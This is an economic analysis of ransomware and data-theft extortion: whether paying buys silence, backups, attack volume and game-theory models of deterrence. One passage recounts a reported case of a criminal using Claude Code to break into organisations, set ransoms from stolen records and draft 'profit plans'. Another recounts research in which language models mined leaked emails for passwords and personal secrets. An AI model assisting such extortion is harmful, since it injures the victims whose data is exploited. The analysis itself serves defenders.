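Silent Ransom got these results with a lot of human labour. Palmer (2026) reports in *Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings* that one member talks to the victim from a script while another operates the victim's computer, coordinating by group chat. The group recruited people for office visits through disguised job advertisements on Telegram, and its apparent leader estimated only one recruit in ten was usable. AI could take over some of the calls and keyboard work, but not the office visits.

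### What silence is worth

Paying attackers to keep stolen data private is worthwhile only if it makes publication less likely. Suppose publication would cost a company $2 million, and the company thinks publication is 90 per cent likely if it refuses to pay and 20 per cent likely if it pays. Paying would then avoid an expected loss of (0.9 − 0.2) × $2 million = $1.4 million, so it makes sense to accept a demand for $1 million. If the company learns that attackers often publish the data anyway, and raises the 20 per cent estimate to 60, paying would avoid an expected loss of only $600,000 and it should refuse. The company's distrust makes it less likely to pay, whether or not it has backups.

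The $2 million should include only losses that the company would avoid if the attacker didn't publish the stolen data. A company that pays may still have to tell regulators and customers about the theft, and they may still sue.

Victims have good reason to doubt that attackers will delete stolen data once paid. In February 2024, British and American police and their partners raided LockBit's systems and found data that the group had promised paying victims it would delete. Until then, many lawyers and incident-response specialists had recommended paying because they expected LockBit to keep its word to protect its future income. They seemed to be right, since few paying victims saw their data published. Even if attackers keep the files, Veeam accepts that payment may reduce the risk of their release in the short or medium term, which could be enough for a company that needs secrecy for only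 a few months.

Sometimes an attacker cannot keep a promise to delete stolen data, even if he wants to. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole sales records, including price quotes, that the market-intelligence company Klue held for its customers. Klue told the customers on 24 June that Icarus said it was taking steps to delete the data. Somebody had reportedly paid a ransom. Then a second group, which had apparently broken into Icarus, posted what looked like samples of the same data and made its own demand for money.

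Silent Ransom's victims had a similar experience when the leaked chats identified several that had paid to keep their breaches secret. Other groups make little effort to appear reliable. In Krebs on Security (2026), Allison Nixon of the security consultancy Unit 221B advises victims of SLSH, an English-speaking gang, to refuse to pay because its record is so erratic. She also advises them to say nothing beyond that refusal, because further contact encourages harassment.

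The clearest evidence that disbelief reduces payment comes from CL0P, a group that repeatedly exploited flaws in widely used business software to steal data from many organisations at once. It encrypted nothing in these campaigns, so better backups cannot explain any change in the share of victims who paid. Coveware estimates that close to 25 per cent of victims paid after the theft from Accellion's software in 2021, about 20 per cent after GoAnywhere in early 2023, and 2.5 per cent after MOVEit a few months later. Coveware recorded no payments after the Cleo thefts in 2024. These estimates come from its own cases and may not hold for other victims.

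Disbelief was only one of the causes. Many MOVEit victims could work out what CL0P had taken, and the Cleo data was not very sensitive. But in 2025 CL0P stole sensitive data from Oracle's E-Business Suite, and most victims could not tell what was missing. That campaign still produced one of the weakest responses of the five, although both conditions should have favoured the attacker. Coveware thinks companies had learned by then how little they would gain by paying.

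A victim may pay even if it doubts that the attackers will delete the stolen data. In the Silent Ransom chats, a law firm cited LockBit's broken promises and demanded proof that Silent Ransom would destroy every copy, though nobody can prove this. The firm's executives had still authorised $1 million.

### Demands that fit the victim

The size of the payment depends partly on how well the attacker knows the victim. Suppose three companies would pay at most $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000 for silence. An attacker who asks all three for the same amount can collect at most $200,000, for instance by asking for $100,000, which two of them would pay. An attacker who knows each company's limit can collect $350,000, because all three pay their maximum. The average payment then rises from $100,000 to about $117,000.

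Attackers already look for such information by hand, as the LockBit affiliates did when they read victims' insurance contracts. But a large theft may contain more documents than anyone would want to read. A language model that read them could be worth more to the attacker than one that made breaking in cheaper. In Galinkin's lower case, a 10 per cent rise in the payment size adds $5,153 to the average profit, more than the $4,200 saved by eliminating the attack cost.

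Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, predicted that criminals would use AI for this kind of extortion. They argue that most criminals have to choose between attacking many people in the same way and studying a few closely. Encrypting files works against many people because nearly everyone wants their files back, though it fails against those with backups. A model can read each victim's files and look for whatever that person would pay most to keep private, so an attacker could study many victims at once.

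Researchers tested how well language models find information an attacker could exploit, using half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional search tool found just over 300 passwords, and about 30 per cent of its hits were wrong. A language model found over 600, with fewer than 5 per cent wrong. Without human help, a model also found personal secrets, including an executive's affair with another employee. The conventional search cost $1.50, while the cheapest models cost $60 to $100, or roughly 40 to 67 cents per employee, at early 2025 prices.

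The experiment tested whether a model could find secrets, not whether their owners would have paid. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model's mistakes matter little to a criminal, because if 10 per cent of attempts fail, he loses only 10 per cent of the value. A mistake could lose him more in a negotiation, because threatening to publish a document that doesn't exist gives the victim reason to doubt his other claims.

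Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and appears to have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, government bodies and emergency services. The criminal used Claude to help break in and copy the data, then to work out how much to demand from the victims' financial records. The ransom notes quoted exact financial figures and employee numbers, and threatened each victim with the regulations of its own industry. Claude also drew up "profit plans" that listed other ways to make money from the data, such as selling it or extorting individual donors.

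The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and were occasionally higher. At $607 per attempt, one $75,000 payment would cover more than 120 attempts. But Anthropic, which banned the accounts, reports only what the criminal demanded, so although the case shows that a model can tailor demands, it leaves open whether tailored demands earn more.

Marchive (2026), in *Ransomware & IA*, a French report from September, says that extortionists now use AI to put a value on stolen data. In November, Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026) reported that Russian hackers had stolen hundreds of thousands of files from an Israeli company and used AI to set the ransom and negotiate. The hackers sought $500,000.

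A group called TITAN claims that its software sorts stolen documents by confidentiality, picks out the most damaging, looks for signs of tax evasion and calculates the most the victim can certainly afford, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-вымогатели* (Самусенко, 2026). The software supposedly handles up to 700 gigabytes in under an hour and runs on the group's own computers, beyond the reach of any AI company's safeguards. The security company Positive Technologies passed on these claims but did not test the software, and TITAN has an obvious interest in frightening victims. Members of another group, The Gentlemen, discussed building something similar in chats that later leaked.

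A victim may also be unwilling to pay as much as it can afford. A model that reads a company's accounts may find $2 million in the bank, but the company has little reason to pay it if it expects the attacker to keep the files anyway. Tailored extortion is likely to work best when the model finds something the victim hoped nobody would notice.

### Why backups are not obsolete

Veeam calls backups "irrelevant" to stolen data, and Coveware writes that even "flawless backups" cannot relieve the pressure created by the threat of exposure. Both are right when attackers have stolen sensitive files. Some go further and say backups defend against a kind of attack that criminals are abandoning.

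Attackers turned to theft partly because backups had made decryption keys harder to sell, and theft is often the weaker threat. Coveware found that 15 per cent of victims paid when attackers only stole data, well below the 48 per cent of encryption victims who paid in the survey by Sophos (2026), although the gap within Coveware's own cases is smaller and sometimes reversed. Coveware still considers encryption the more effective means of extortion and expects some groups to return to it as fewer victims pay for silence. A company that had given up its backups would then have to buy a key to recover its data.

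Changing one assumption in the earlier illustration shows roughly how much theft weakens the case for backups. The illustration assumed that 50 per cent of victims without a recoverable backup pay, and 10 per cent of those with one. Suppose instead that 15 per cent of victims with a recoverable backup pay, all of them to keep stolen data from being published. If the share of victims with such a backup doubles from 30 to 60 per cent, the payment probability falls from 39.5 to 29 per cent, a drop of 10.5 points compared with 12 in the original illustration. In Galinkin's lower case, that smaller fall costs the attacker about $9,700 per attempt instead of $11,000.

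This assumes that the average payment for silence is the same as for decryption keys. Since 15 per cent of victims with backups pay, compared with half of those without, an attacker would earn more on average from a victim with a backup if the average payment for silence were more than about 3.3 times the average for keys. Coveware publishes one average for all payments, so the ratio is unknown. It is probably high for law firms and low for a factory that mainly needs its machines running again. Backups therefore remain a good defence for the factory, but the law firm also needs other defences.

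### Defences against theft

A company has to detect intruders early because it cannot take back stolen copies, even if it can restore the encrypted files. Intruders usually explore the network and search for valuable files before stealing anything. Coveware saw such exploration in 52 per cent of its cases in the second quarter of 2026 and recommends treating it as an alarm, especially near file servers and backup systems. Copying is harder to spot because attackers use ordinary file-transfer tools and cloud storage.

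To counter callers who pose as IT support, Palmer recommends that staff check unexpected requests through a separate, known channel, and that companies limit which remote-access programs employees can install. Both measures lower the attackers' success rate without relying on victims to resist more firmly in negotiations.

Other defences make a successful theft less profitable. A company that keeps good records of who opened and copied its files can find out what the attacker has, as many MOVEit victims did, without relying on the attacker's account. Telling clients about a breach promptly, as Coveware advises law firms in particular to do, also gives the attacker less leverage.

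The simplest defence is to hold less data, because an attacker can't threaten to publish what a company has already deleted. Keeping ten years of old email used to carry little extra risk, since few criminals would have read it all in the hope of finding something damaging. AI makes deletion more important because an attacker could use a model to read all of Enron's old email for less than the price of a night in a hotel.

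## Attack volume and total profit

An attacker's total profit is the attack volume, N (the number of attempts), times the average profit per attempt, minus fixed costs such as programmers' salaries. If better backups halve the average profit per attempt but AI lets him attack twice as often, his total profit may not fall. Whether backups reduce it therefore depends on how far N can rise and what limits it.

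### Four meanings of "still work"

Whether backups still work could mean any of four questions. Do backups reduce the profit from each attempt? Do attackers earn less in total than they would without backups? Do they earn less than they did in the past? Do backups make ransomware so unprofitable that attackers give up? The answers below use Galinkin's lower case. They assume that AI cuts the cost of an attempt from $4,200 to $42, and that better backups lower the payment probability from 56 to 28 per cent.

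Backups reduce the profit per attempt by 50 per cent, from $51,488 to $25,723. This is almost as large as the 54 per cent reduction at the old cost.

Backups also reduce the total profit from a given number of attacks, and the reduction grows with the number of attacks. Halving the payment probability costs attackers $25.8 million over 1,000 attempts and $51.5 million over 2,000.

Attackers may still earn more in total than they used to. The average profit per attempt was $47,330 before AI and the extra backups, and is now $25,723, so attackers need 1.84 times as many attempts to earn the same total. If volume triples, they earn more than before, but half as much as they would if victims had not improved their backups. A rise in total profit therefore does not prove that backups have stopped working.

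Backups are very unlikely to drive attackers out, because an attempt costs $42 and breaks even if about one victim in 2,200 pays. They could still force a group with high fixed costs to close. A group that spends $5 million a year on salaries and servers needs 98 attempts a year to cover them if 56 per cent of victims pay, and 195 if 28 per cent do. If it can make only 150, it will close at the lower rate, even though the average attempt still makes money. Its affiliates would probably move to another group.

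### A fixed number of skilled people

A hypothetical group has ten skilled intruders, who can each make ten attempts a year. Better backups do not change the number of attempts, because each one is still profitable. If the cost is $42, total profit falls from $5.15 million to $2.57 million, in the same proportion as profit per attempt.

AI loosens this limit. If a model does the hands-on work and each person can supervise 20 attempts a year instead of 10, the group makes $5.14 million despite the better backups, up from $4.73 million before AI.

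Other kinds of labour may then run short. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, describes how this happened with stolen bank passwords. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method. Each mule is usable only once or twice, so the number of mules limits what thieves can earn, and stealing more passwords doesn't help. Ransomware attackers avoid reversible transfers by demanding cryptocurrency, but they still depend on launderers.

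### When each further attempt costs more

Attackers may not face a fixed limit on the number of attacks. They can attack the easiest networks first, then move on to ones that take longer to enter, need more expensive access or require more skilled intruders. A simple model is that the Nth attempt costs c + kN, so each attempt costs k more than the one before.

Let m stand for s × q × x − c, the profit on an attempt before this extra cost. The attacker keeps going until the next attempt would earn nothing, which happens when kN = m, so he makes m / k attempts. The extra costs add up to kN² / 2. Subtracting them from mN gives a total profit of

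m² / (2k) = (s × q × x − c)² / (2k).

Because m is squared, halving it cuts total profit to a quarter. Halving the payment probability reduces total profit by 75 per cent when c is $42 and by 79 per cent when c is $4,200. Backups reduce profit more here than when the number of attempts is fixed, because they also make the hardest targets not worth attacking.

AI may lower k as well as c, for instance if a model needs little extra time to adapt to an unfamiliar network. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that AI increases the chance of success that each extra dollar buys, so attackers can target systems that used to cost too much to attack.

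In the table below, attackers start with 100 attempts, which requires k to be $473. AI then cuts k to a quarter of that and c from $4,200 to $42.

| | Attempts | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, 56% of victims pay | 100 | $2.37 million |
| Before AI, 28% pay | 46 | $0.49 million |
| With AI, 56% pay | 435 | $11.20 million |
| With AI, 28% pay | 217 | $2.80 million |

With both AI and better backups, attackers make 18 per cent more than they did before either. Without the better backups, they would make almost five times the original amount. Better backups reduce attackers' profit by $8.4 million with AI, compared with $1.9 million before it.

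The 18 per cent gain requires both costs, k and c, to fall. If k falls to a quarter of its starting value but c stays at $4,200, total profit falls by 17 per cent. If c falls to $42, AI has to cut k by about 70 per cent for attackers to earn as much as before. Nobody has measured k for ransomware, so these figures show only how large a change would be needed.

### When attackers crowd each other

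Victims who can pay may also be scarce. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) used a model of fishing in open waters to study this problem in phishing, where criminals trick people into giving up their passwords. Each fisherman gains from another trip but leaves fewer fish for everyone else, and nobody can keep other boats out. More boats arrive until the average catch just covers the cost of a trip, including what the crew could have earned at other work. By then, overfishing has left the stock yielding less than it would with fewer boats.

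Under this model, cheaper phishing makes phishers poorer as a group. The first to adopt a cheaper method make a profit, but others copy them until average revenue falls to the new, lower cost. Herley and Florêncio therefore see a rise in phishing as a sign of failure. They also allow for each stolen dollar to shrink the pool of money available to phishers by more than a dollar, because victims become more careful with what they have left. Coveware has noticed something similar in extortion. Criminals often steal the same company's customer data more than once a year through different software suppliers, and after the first theft the company learns that paying achieves little.

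This example assumes that average revenue per attempt falls in a straight line from $51,530, when there are few attackers, to zero at 1,000 attempts. If each attempt costs $4,200, new attackers keep arriving until there are 918 attempts. Together they collect $3.86 million and spend all of it on attacking. A single gang controlling all attacks would stop at 459 attempts and make $10.9 million in profit. If the cost per attempt falls to $42, competition raises the number of attempts to 999 and reduces total revenue to about $42,000.

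Once competition has eliminated attackers' profit, backups can no longer reduce it, but they can still reduce the number of attacks. Halving the probability that a victim pays lowers that number from 918 to 837 at the old cost, but only from 999 to 998 at a cost of $42.

Real ransomware is far from this extreme, since average payments are still many times the cost of an attack. The risk of arrest and the need for skill keep some rivals away. Herley and Florêncio mention a parallel with the English privateers who raided Spanish and French ships between 1625 and 1630. Danger and poor information kept competitors out for a time, but the unusually high profits were gone within four years. AI may bring in more rivals by reducing the skill an attacker needs. It can also make smaller companies worth attacking, but it doesn't create more companies with money.

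Attackers can also keep attacking when the average attempt loses money. Herley and Florêncio compare this to a gold rush, in which each prospector hopes for the best result but most end up closer to the average. News of a $6 million settlement could attract more extortionists than the average payment justifies.

### What happened in 2025

The 2025 figures look like crowding, with more attacks each bringing in less revenue. Ransomware groups claimed 50 per cent more victims than in 2024, but the payments that Chainalysis traced fell by 8 per cent, from $892 million to $820 million, according to *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*. Revenue per claimed attack therefore fell by about 39 per cent. Corsin Camichel, the founder of eCrime.ch, which supplied the victim count, told Chainalysis that attackers seem to be "working harder for diminishing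 returns". The 2025 total was also somewhat below the totals for 2020 and 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*.

The 8 per cent fall in total payments will probably disappear when Chainalysis revises its 2025 estimate. It first put the 2024 total at $813 million, then raised it to $892 million as it connected more payments to attackers. It expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million in the same way. The first estimate for 2025, $820 million, is about 1 per cent higher than the first estimate for 2024, but revenue per claimed attack still falls by 33 per cent on those figures. ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* notes that Chainalysis raised its 2022 total by 24 per cent. The 2025 total would have to rise by 63 per cent, to about $1.34 billion, for revenue per claimed attack to have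 held steady.

Revenue per attack can rise even when attacks increase. American financial institutions report suspected ransomware payments to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury. The Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) says that reported incidents rose by 25 per cent in 2023 and payments by 77 per cent, to $1.1 billion, before payments dropped in 2024. Revenue per reported incident therefore rose by about 42 per cent in 2023. The payments in the American reports alone matched the $1.1 billion that Chainalysis traced worldwide for 2023, which suggests that tracing misses many payments.

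### Why refusals inflate the count

A claimed attack is usually a name on a leak site, the web page where a group threatens or shames its victims. Groups mostly post victims who have not paid, so the count can rise because more victims refuse to pay. A speaker raised this possibility in SANS's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less*. If attackers hit 100 companies and the number that pay falls from 60 to 30, the number of names on leak sites could rise from 40 to 70 with no increase in attacks.

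Leak sites are unreliable in other ways. The incident-response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied names from other groups' sites. Some claims are false, and a listed victim may have paid.

The fall in payment rates determines how much of the 50 per cent rise came from refusals. Chainalysis thinks the share of ransoms paid may have fallen to a record low of 28 per cent in 2025. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* gives rates of 78.9 per cent for 2022 and 62.8 per cent for 2024, and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives 72.2 per cent for 2023.

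These figures don't match other series well. Chainalysis' rate for 2025 is close to Coveware's, but its rates for the earlier years are about twice Coveware's. Sophos' survey shows almost no change between 2024 and 2025, while Chainalysis' rate fell by more than half.

Chainalysis does not explain how it calculated the 28 per cent. It may have divided the number of payments by the number of leak-site posts, which would overstate the payment rate because most victims who pay never appear on a leak site. If 40 of 100 victims pay and the other 60 appear on leak sites, dividing 40 by 60 gives 67 per cent instead of 40. Correcting Chainalysis' figures on this assumption gives 44, 42, 39 and 22 per cent for 2022 to 2025, much closer to Coveware's 41, 37, 30 and 24 per cent. This is a guess, but it would explain why Chainalysis' earlier rates are so high.

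The table shows what the 50 per cent rise in claimed attacks would mean under each set of payment rates, if groups posted every victim who refused to pay and nobody else. It uses Chainalysis' current totals of $892 million and $820 million.

| Payment rates | 2024 | 2025 | Change in successful attacks | Change in revenue per successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos | 49% | 48% | +47% | −38% |
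| Coveware | 30% | 24% | +38% | −33% |
| Chainalysis, corrected as above | 39% | 22% | +18% | −22% |
| Chainalysis, as published | 63% | 28% | −22% | +19% |

All the rates except Chainalysis' published ones imply that attackers hit more victims in 2025 and earned less from each. This is more believable than the opposite, which Chainalysis' rates imply. Revenue could have fallen for many reasons, including better backups, distrust of attackers' promises and smaller victims, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

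### Signs from 2026

Claimed attacks grew slowly at first in 2026. Bitdefender counted 4,641 in the first half of the year, 6 per cent more than the 4,381 a year earlier, according to the Swiss news report *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (inside-it.ch, 2026). The consumer-research firm Comparitech found 19 per cent more attacks in July than in June (Coker, *Ransomware Surges in July After Q2 Lull*, 2026). By another count, the third quarter had a record 2,830 victims.

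No comparable total for payments will be available until Chainalysis' next annual report, and the firms that handle individual cases report opposite trends. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, attackers' revenue per case more than doubled among Coveware's clients but fell by almost half among GuidePoint's. If Coveware's clients were typical, attackers would have earned far more in 2026 than in 2025. Neither firm's clients are a representative sample, so the fall in revenue per attack may have continued or reversed.

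### The expected value in 2026

The table below replaces Galinkin's figures with newer ones. It uses the 56 per cent success rate from Sophos's 2026 survey, the current cost of $607, and payment figures from Coveware and GuidePoint, whose clients differ from the organisations Sophos surveyed.

Bitdefender counted 4,381 claimed victims in the first half of 2025, so there were about 8,800 in the whole year if the second half was similar. If 24 per cent of all victims paid, as in Coveware's cases, and groups posted the rest, there were about 11,500 successful attacks. The payments Chainalysis traced then average $71,000 per successful attack, including those where the victim didn't pay.

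| Source of payment figures | Payment probability | Mean payment | Revenue per attempt | Profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware, Q2 2026 | 19% | $1,880,612 | $200,100 | $199,500 |
| Coveware, Q3 2026 | about 20% | $1,025,278 | $114,800 | $114,200 |
| GuidePoint, Q3 2026 | 21% | $321,000 | $37,200 | $36,600 |
| Traced payments, 2025 | 24% | about $296,000 | $39,800 | $39,200 |

The estimates of expected revenue per attempt differ more than fivefold, but all are far above the cost of an attempt. Halving the probability of payment would reduce an attacker's expected revenue by $18,600 to $100,000 per attempt. With GuidePoint's figures, an attacker would still break even if about one victim in 300 paid.

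The table omits Sophos' payment rate of 48 per cent because Sophos published only the median payment, and the formula uses the mean, which can move in the opposite direction. In the third quarter of 2026, the median payment among Coveware's clients rose by 167 per cent while the mean fell by 45 per cent. Attackers' revenue per case fell from $357,000 to $205,000, but using the median would have shown it more than doubling. In the second quarter, using the median would have put the profit per attempt at about $15,400 instead of $199,500.

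These high averages hide the attempts that bring in less revenue, where cost matters most and attackers have more reason to automate. If an attempt brings in $5,000 on average, cutting its cost from $4,200 to $607 raises profit more than fivefold, from $800 to $4,393. If better backups halved the revenue to $2,500, an attacker still paying $4,200 would lose $1,700 per attempt, while one using AI would still make $1,893.

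### Who is worth attacking

Small organisations once had some protection because attacking them took effort. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) explains why by dividing attacks into two kinds. The cost of a scalable attack grows much more slowly than the number of people it reaches. For example, sending ten million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending five million (Threatpost, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*). A non-scalable attack requires work on each victim, so attacking twice as many costs twice as much.

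Herley's example is a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the campaign just broke even, the same money would pay for an hour of minimum-wage work on each of only 386 people. An attacker who worked this way would need about 900,000 times as much revenue per person to earn as much. Researching each person raises the success rate, but by far less than that. In one experiment, ordinary phishing emails fooled 16 per cent of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72 per cent, or 4.5 times as many.

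An attacker who works on each victim must therefore look for people worth far more than average, and Herley notes that such people are rare. Fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have more than the average wealth, because a small number of very rich people raise the average. Most people escape such attacks, even if their security is poor, because they are not worth the effort.

Ransomware combines a scalable encryption program with an intrusion that is not scalable. AI lowers the cost of the intrusion per victim, which lets attackers target victims who have less money. It does not make the intrusion scalable in Herley's sense, because a model that costs $168 for one network costs about $336 for two. Carlini and colleagues argue that criminals have mostly ignored software with few users for a related reason. Finding a flaw in a program with 10,000 users costs less than finding one in a program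 with ten million, but not a thousand times less.

Attackers also have to work out which victims will pay. Herley argues in his 2016 paper that this is harder than it looks, because the rarer such victims are, the better the attacker must be at recognising them. Suppose 5 per cent of attempts on small firms end in a $10,000 payment. If each attempt costs $4,200, the attacker needs 42 per cent of them to end in payment to break even. He must find a sign, such as an industry or an old piece of software, that is about 14 times as common among firms that will pay as among those that won't. By Herley's figures, a mammogram distinguishes women with breast cancer from women without it about as well as that.

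At a cost of $607, the sign needs to be only 1.2 times as common, and at $42 the attacker can attack such firms at random. If better backups halve the share of attempts that end in payment, the sign must be 28 times as common at the old cost and 2.5 times as common at $607, but at $42 the attacker still needs no sign. Better backups can therefore still force an attacker who spends $607 to choose victims more carefully, but not one who spends $42.

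### Are attackers moving to smaller victims?

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will make it worthwhile for criminals to attack many organisations that previously weren't worth their time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reaches a similar result. In its models of ransomware risk, AI increases the number of attackers who target small companies and the number of successful attacks they carry out, but hardly changes the number of attackers who target large companies. Both results are forecasts rather than counts of real attacks.

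Camichel sees fewer large intrusions and more attacks on small and medium-sized companies, which attackers assume will pay faster. In Sophos' 2026 survey, organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped 34 per cent of attacks before encryption or extortion, compared with 46 per cent for those with 3,001 to 5,000 employees. The ransomware group Akira shows that attacking many organisations can be profitable without high demands. In the summer of 2025, it used a software flaw to attack a record number of organisations of all sizes. Coveware reports that this approach cost Akira little and usually led to lower demands, but that its victims paid more often than average.

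Other evidence suggests that victims are getting larger. The median payment traced by Chainalysis rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025, which The Record attributes to gangs focusing on larger victims. Among Coveware's clients, the median victim size grew by half in the second quarter of 2026, to 750 employees. The trends towards smaller victims and larger payments could both be real, because Camichel describes everyone the groups claim to have attacked, while the median payment covers only those who paid. If attackers hit more small companies but few of them pay, the typical victim gets smaller while the typical payment gets larger.

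Firms that count cases may also miss the smallest victims. A shop with eight employees is unlikely to hire a negotiator, and organisations with ten or fewer employees made up only 5 per cent of Coveware's cases.

### Attackers who work alone

Cheaper intrusion could also let people attack without joining a group. Conti needed a main team of dozens, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* suggests that an AI model may soon do all the work of an attack once the criminal names the target and the goal. According to Veeam, "lone wolves", which include individuals and very small groups, accounted for 17 per cent of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 13 per cent in the first.

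The rise did not last, and Coveware reports that lone wolves made up only 6 per cent of cases in the third quarter. None of these figures shows how many lone wolves used AI, and a lone wolf may just be an affiliate who has left a group.

The ransomware trade as a whole became more fragmented. The top five entries in Coveware's ranking accounted for about half of its cases in the second quarter, while the top six accounted for only 29 per cent in the third. Fragmentation makes crowding more likely. A gang that controlled most attacks would have reason to protect its future income by keeping its promises and sparing recent victims. When one of many small gangs cheats a victim, it bears little of the harm, because most of the victims who then refuse to pay would have paid other gangs.

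An affiliate who leaves a group that charges a 20 per cent commission raises his share of each ransom from 80 to 100 per cent, a gain of a quarter, but loses the group's reputation. Established groups have a record of how they price, bargain and deliver decryption keys, which helps victims predict what a payment will buy. A lone attacker has little or no record, and Coveware's Ray Umerley warns that such an attacker may be improvising, exaggerating what he stole or unable to deliver what he promises. Umerley therefore advises victims to move more slowly with lone attackers and test their claims. If this caution lowers the probability of payment from 20 per cent to below 16 per cent, the attacker would have earned more by staying in the group.

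## When attackers and defenders respond to each other

Galinkin's calculation holds every probability fixed. In practice, attackers whose income falls can lower their demands, pick other victims or quit, and organisations decide how much to spend on backups partly by how likely they think an attack is. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, can represent these responses. Researchers use it to find an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own.

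### Deterrence that everyone shares

*On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) models one attacker and two groups of organisations, such as hospitals and universities. Each organisation decides how much effort to put into backups, while the attacker decides how hard to attack each group and sets a single ransom for everyone. If an attack succeeds, the victim then pays or refuses.

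The last decision, whether to pay the ransom, is the easiest to solve. If losing all its data would cost an organisation L, and it has put effort B into backups, refusing to pay costs it L / B, because more frequent backups leave less unsaved work. The organisation therefore pays any ransom up to L / B. An attacker who knows this demands L / B, so doubling the backup effort halves the ransom.

The success rate is A / (D + A), where A is the attacker's total effort and D is the difficulty of attacking. Extra effort brings in fewer and fewer new victims, since organisations hear about the attacks and take precautions. With a single group of n organisations, the attacker's profit is

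n × A / (D + A) × L / B − uA − f,

where u is the cost of one unit of effort and f is the fixed cost of developing the ransomware. Let R stand for nL / B, the income he would have if every attack succeeded. At the best level of effort his profit is (√R − √(Du))² − f, so it disappears once backup effort reaches

B = nL / (√(Du) + √f)².

In Laszka and colleagues' main example, there are 100 organisations, L is 5, and D, u and f are each 10. Deterring the attacker takes a backup effort of 2.89, while organisations that feared only disk failures and other accidents would choose 2.12. Raising the effort from 2.12 to 2.89 costs each organisation about 0.2, whereas failing to deter the attacker costs each about 3.9 in ransoms and lost work. If the organisations could make a binding agreement, they would choose deterrence.

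Without one, each organisation is better off leaving it to the others. If one of the 100 cuts its backups to 2.12, it would be willing to pay a higher ransom than the rest, but the attacker sets one price for everyone, and the other 99 would refuse to pay if that price rose. Attacks therefore remain unprofitable, and the organisation keeps its saving. In this example, as many as 73 could cut back before attacks became profitable again, but if all 100 reason this way, the attacks return.

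Laszka and colleagues also consider organisations that give too little weight to future losses and so put off backups. Even when organisations give these losses nearly full weight, their choices still differ from what would be best for them as a group. For some values, the game never settles, and choices alternate between two nearby outcomes.

AI could let attackers tailor the ransom to each organisation, as some extortionists already claim to do. Better backups would then lower an organisation's own ransom, giving it more reason to invest in them. But deterrence would also be more fragile, because the attacker could charge more to any organisation that cut back on them.

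When an attacker can choose between two groups, better backups in one can harm the other. Suppose hospitals would pay up to 1.5 and universities up to 1, and the groups are the same size. The attacker earns most by attacking only hospitals. If hospitals improve their backups until they would pay only 0.8, he switches to universities. His income per victim falls by a third, from 1.5 to 1, rather than by nearly half, as it would if he could attack only hospitals. Laszka and colleagues found switches like this in their simulations. At one such point, hospitals with more accidental data loss would end up better off, because the accidents made them keep better backups and the attacker went elsewhere.

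The model leaves out rival attackers, backups that fail without warning, and spending on prevention. It covers only the sale of decryption keys, not data theft.

### Deterrence when attacks are cheap

When attacks cost less, organisations need more backup effort to deter them. The table uses the same example and changes only u, the cost of a unit of attack effort. The last two columns give each organisation's total cost from backups, accidents and attacks. In the last column, organisations keep their backup effort at 2.12, the level they would choose if they feared only accidents.

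| Cost of attack effort (u) | Backup effort that deters | Cost per organisation with deterrence | Cost per organisation without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 12.9 | 13.1 |
| 0.1 | 28.9 | 29.0 | 14.6 |

A hundredfold fall in the cost of effort raises the number of backups needed only tenfold, because the attacker still has to pay the fixed cost of developing ransomware. If AI cut both costs a hundredfold, the number of backups needed would rise a hundredfold, to 289.

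Under Laszka and colleagues' formulas, deterrence remains worthwhile until u falls to about 1. The formulas therefore do not support their conclusion that deterrence stops being realistic once u falls to 10, where it still roughly halves each organisation's costs. At 0.1, organisations would spend twice as much on deterrence as they would lose by tolerating the attacks.

Backups still reduce the attacker's profit even after deterrence has become too expensive. At a cost of 0.1, doubling the backup effort from 2.12 to 4.24 cuts the profit by 56 per cent, from 196 to 87. At a cost of 10, the same change would have ended the attacks.

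### A game in which backups help the attacker

Fang, Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Should the Ransomware be Paid?*, found that backups can raise an attacker's profit. In their model, some attackers deliver the decryption key after payment and others do not. The victim cannot tell which kind he faces, and the attacker does not know how much the victim values the files.

A victim without a backup can abandon the files, pay at once, or hire technicians to try to crack the encryption and perhaps pay if they fail. A victim with a backup can also try to restore it. Fang and colleagues prove that, for ransoms that are not too large, backups lower the expected profit of both kinds of attacker if

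cost of restoring ≤ chance that restoring works × cost of trying to crack the encryption.

If cracking costs $100,000 and the backup works 70 per cent of the time, restoring must cost no more than $70,000.

In the counterexample, the average victim values the files at 1. Cracking costs 0.3, restoring costs 0.6, and each works 30 per cent of the time. The condition fails because 0.6 is far more than 0.09. For an attacker who delivers keys, backups raise the best ransom from about 0.43 to 0.67 and roughly double the profit, from 0.05 to 0.11.

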